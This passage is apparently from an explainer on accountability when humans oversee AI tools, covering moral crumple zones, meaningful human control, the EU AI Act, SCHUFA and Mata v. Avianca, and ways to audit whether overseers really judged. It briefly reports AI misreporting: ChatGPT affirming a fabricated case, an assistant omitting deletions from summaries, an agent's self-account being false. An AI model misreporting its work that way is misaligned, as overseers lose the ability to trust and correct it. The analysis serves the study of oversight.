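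Adding a supervisor doesn't always help. Matthias thinks people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do, or one that handles too many variables too quickly. He mentions a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. The program would be unnecessary if a pathologist were there to check every diagnosis.

The gap may be narrower than Matthias suggests, because people can foresee that a learning machine will make mistakes even if they can't foresee which ones. The building's owner chose to install the lift and can answer for that choice, including whether to provide a manual override. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the executive's half-hour, but someone can still explain why the lift was there and what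 limits it had.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

When it is unclear who is accountable, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A human operator who becomes a moral crumple zone protects the technology by taking the blame for something they had limited control over.

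One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was losing its cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. Early headlines still blamed human error.

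The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how rules can shift blame for a system's failure onto its human operators. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they raised the nose until the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Yet under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilots a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the crew could have failed.

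Elish doesn't deny that operators make mistakes, and a few famous accidents can't show how often they get too much of the blame. In one exception she describes, the press blamed the computer after a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators had spent months on the problem before it became public, and the technicians' only sign of the fault had been patients' reports of pain. Operators are more exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and they visibly had a chance to stop it, and an approval prompt gives them that visible chance.

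A fatal 2018 crash in Arizona shows that an operator can be at fault and still bear more than their share of the blame. A self-driving Uber test car hit a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking down. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report listed the driver's distraction by a phone first among the causes. It also criticised Uber for poor supervision of its drivers and for failing to guard against complacency. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

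Passi and Singh see the same risk for people who use AI agents. They point out that when OpenAI announced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control". A user who can pause the agent but can't tell when to pause it could be blamed for harm they had little chance of preventing.

### Tracing an outcome to someone who understood

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what must be true for people to remain responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it means that people should stay in control of lethal decisions. Having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person might only press a button when a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions.

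The first is *tracking*, which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. They describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The program that deletes files with matching names and sizes has the same defect. The company wants to remove copies, and files that match in name and size are usually, but not always, copies.

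The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The two kinds of understanding can easily end up in different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Likewise, an engineer at the firm that makes the overseer's assistant might know that it tends to leave deletions out of long summaries, but assume that customers read the logs. The overseer might expect to answer for the night's work but think the summaries are complete. A one-line warning from the engineer would correct the overseer's mistake.

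Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier decision. Drunk drivers may be incapable of driving safely when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots similarly have a duty to check beforehand whether a cockpit will let them act as they should, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible. An overseer who discovers on the first day that the assistant hides the file lists should report it to the manager before approving anything. If the manager then does nothing, responsibility for the lost invoices traces back to the manager.

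These conditions are less demanding than they may sound. One person anywhere in the chain can satisfy the tracing condition, even if the overseer at the screen understands nothing. The condition therefore helps ensure that someone can answer for a mistake, but not that anyone will catch it. Meaningful control also does not make a system's use good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is to blame because of that control.

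### Does the user own the tool's errors?

The extended mind thesis suggests a simpler answer, which is that if the assistant is part of the overseer's thinking, its mistake is the overseer's. A treasurer who misremembers an account number and sends money to the wrong bank can't blame their memory the way they could blame a careless colleague.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They cite Clark and Chalmers to support counting machines as part of that process. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it. By the same reasoning, "the AI told me so" is a poor excuse for someone who chose to rely on an AI.

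However, this argument could let the tool's developers off too lightly. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that if we see users as merely extended by a tool, we will probably hold the users responsible, and the developer's responsibility "may be diluted". They compare this with software licences, which usually put responsibility on the user. Where the law bans a fully automated system or demands a human supervisor, a company could even exploit this view by putting an "extended" person in front of much the same system, who would contribute little but take the blame.

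The treasurer's memory also differs from the assistant in that no company designed it, sells it or can alter it overnight. This difference can matter under Fischer and Ravizza's theory, because a process isn't a person's own if someone else has manipulated it. Suppose an update stops the assistant from listing deletions and the maker tells no one. The overseer had accepted only the earlier version. Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend that certification cover what happens when such a tool changes or stops working, as well as how it performs in normal use.

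Holding the overseer responsible doesn't have to make the maker less responsible. If two people each fail to lock a shared door, neither is excused by the other's failure. A court has to divide the damages between them, but blame isn't a fixed amount to be shared out. So the overseer may be to blame for not opening the list of files, and the maker for a tool that labeled different files as duplicates.

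It is reasonable to hold overseers accountable only for errors they could have caught with the time, information and authority they had. This limit follows from the idea that responsibility requires control and knowledge, and we can apply it without deciding where a person's mind ends and the tool begins.

### What a team needs so that someone can answer

Several people at the company and its suppliers could have saved the invoices, at different times and in different ways. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, people oversee single outputs. In systemic oversight, they look at patterns over time and redesign the system. In compliance oversight, they enforce laws and contracts. The overseer at the prompt does only real-time oversight.

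For each way the deletion could have gone wrong, the company needs to know who could have prevented it and have a record that would show this:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant called different files duplicates | Its maker, and whoever at the company approved its use | The verdict, the files it compared and the test results |
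| The overseer had time to open the list but didn't | The overseer | What the screen showed and what the overseer opened |
| The overseer had far too many requests to check | The manager who set the workload | Daily numbers of requests and hours |
| An update made the assistant worse | The maker, and anyone at the company who knew and kept quiet | Dated versions and notices of changes |

More than one row may apply to the same accident. The company also needs someone who is accountable for the whole arrangement, or each person in the table can blame someone in another row.

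Passi and Singh recommend settling much of this before an agent starts work. The company should require access to the relevant logs and the right to an independent assessment, so that it doesn't depend on the supplier's goodwill after an accident. It should define what counts as an incident, including a right answer reached by a wrong method. It should also say who may stop the agent, withdraw its passwords or demand that it repeat a task. Asking the agent afterwards to explain its actions is a poor substitute for records, since its account may be incomplete or false.

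### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides these duties between makers and users. Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. These organisations must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, provided the logs are under their control. Both articles put the duty on organisations, which gives employees some protection from being blamed for failures they had little control over.

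The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education and credit scoring. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the original date was 2 August 2026, and the duties for systems under Annex I now begin in August 2028. Annex I covers AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts. An agent that tidies a company's files would probably not count as high-risk.

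Article 14 requires less than the experiments on automation bias suggest is necessary, because awareness of the bias may not stop people from following bad advice. The article requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. For systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, it generally requires two qualified people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. That is a stronger safeguard, as long as they don't both defer to the same match score.

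### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it affects them significantly. An organisation might hope to avoid this rule by having an employee confirm whatever the computer recommends, which raises the question of who really decided.

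In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the EU Court of Justice made this harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but refused to reveal how much weight it gave to each piece of information. It also argued that the banks made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

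The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could refuse to explain it on the grounds that it hadn't made the decision.

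The judgment focuses on the step that settles the matter rather than on the person who formally decides. It doesn't define "strongly", so national courts have to examine how people use a score in practice. It protects people who are the subject of a decision, so it wouldn't apply to the deletion of archive_2.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

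### What a lawyer's signature means

Professional rules can make one person answer for a tool's errors, and such rules seem fairest where checking is easy. In the US case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline, and the output included several made-up court decisions. When he asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, the reply was yes. A colleague signed the court filing without reading any of the cases.

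Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool isn't improper in itself, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also considered that they had stood by the citations after the court and the other side questioned them.

The lawyers met both conditions of responsibility. They could have refused to file the document, and they could have discovered within minutes that the cases didn't exist by searching a legal database, as their profession had trained them to do. It would be much less fair to apply the same rule to an overseer who has 15 seconds to approve a program in a language they don't know. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what they sign only if they had a real opportunity to check it.

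Nor does the threat of punishment guarantee that people will check. Courts have since sanctioned many other lawyers for the same mistake.

### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green argues that requiring a human overseer can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He also found that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, because a human is supposedly there to correct them. Governments and suppliers can then blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

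Suppose a city wants to use a program that wrongly flags many families for benefit fraud. Without an overseer, the city council might reject it. If the city promises that a caseworker will review every flag, the council may approve it, even though the caseworker follows the program nearly every time. The rule requiring human oversight has then helped a bad system into use and left the caseworker to take the blame for its errors.

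Green would shift the main burden from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that case through a democratic process. If experiments showed that caseworkers didn't catch the false flags, the city couldn't use their presence to justify the program.

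One response is to design institutions that assume overseers are fallible. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux draws on how democracies limit and check people in power. His principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their terms and making some decisions collectively. He also distinguishes overseers who must act for a decision to be made from those who correct it afterwards, because the two need different support. His approach extends Green's argument more than it rejects it.

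Another reply is that overseers have purposes besides catching errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), such as slowing a process down, giving reasons for a decision and treating the people affected with dignity. A family accused of fraud may want to explain its situation to a person even if that person is no more accurate than the program. But this argument justifies only overseers who have time to listen and power to change the result, and an agency shouldn't present such a person as protection against the program's errors.

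Green's remedy has limits too. Private companies rarely put their software to a public vote. Suppliers also change AI systems often, so the agency would have to repeat its tests after important updates, which takes time and money.

Still, his demand for evidence fills a gap in the AI Act. Article 27 will require public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight, but that description can be accurate even if the overseers catch none of the system's errors.

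### Evidence that someone really judged

An approval in a log proves only that someone clicked. To find out whether the overseer judged, an investigator could begin with how often they disagreed with the tool. Suppose an audit shows that an assistant was wrong in 20 of 1,000 verdicts. An overseer who catches 60% of errors should have rejected about 12. If such an overseer had a 1.2% chance of rejecting each verdict, the chance of no rejections at all would be

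(1 − 0.012)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000006,

or about one in 175,000. An overseer with no rejections was therefore almost certainly not catching errors at that rate.

Twelve rejections wouldn't prove that the overseer was careful. Someone who rejected 12 verdicts at random would catch only 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 errors on average. The investigator has to compare the rejected verdicts with the errors that the audit found. If the assistant had made no errors, even a careful overseer would have rejected nothing, so the company would need planted errors to tell careful overseers from careless ones.

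In a single case like archive_2, records of how the overseer worked could show whether the overseer opened the list of files and wrote down a view before seeing the verdict. A short reason in the overseer's own words is more informative than a ticked box, especially if it mentions something the assistant didn't, such as "last month's invoices; no other copy found". That shows the overseer looked at the folder and knew what mattered.

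Overseers who know that the company logs their clicks may open every list without reading any, and an assistant can write their reasons for them. A good result on planted errors is much harder to fake, as is a correct explanation given to a colleague without the assistant's help. The same file should include records of the overseer's workload and authority. If these show that the overseer had only eight seconds to decide, or had asked for the invoices to be protected and been refused, the investigator should question the manager next.
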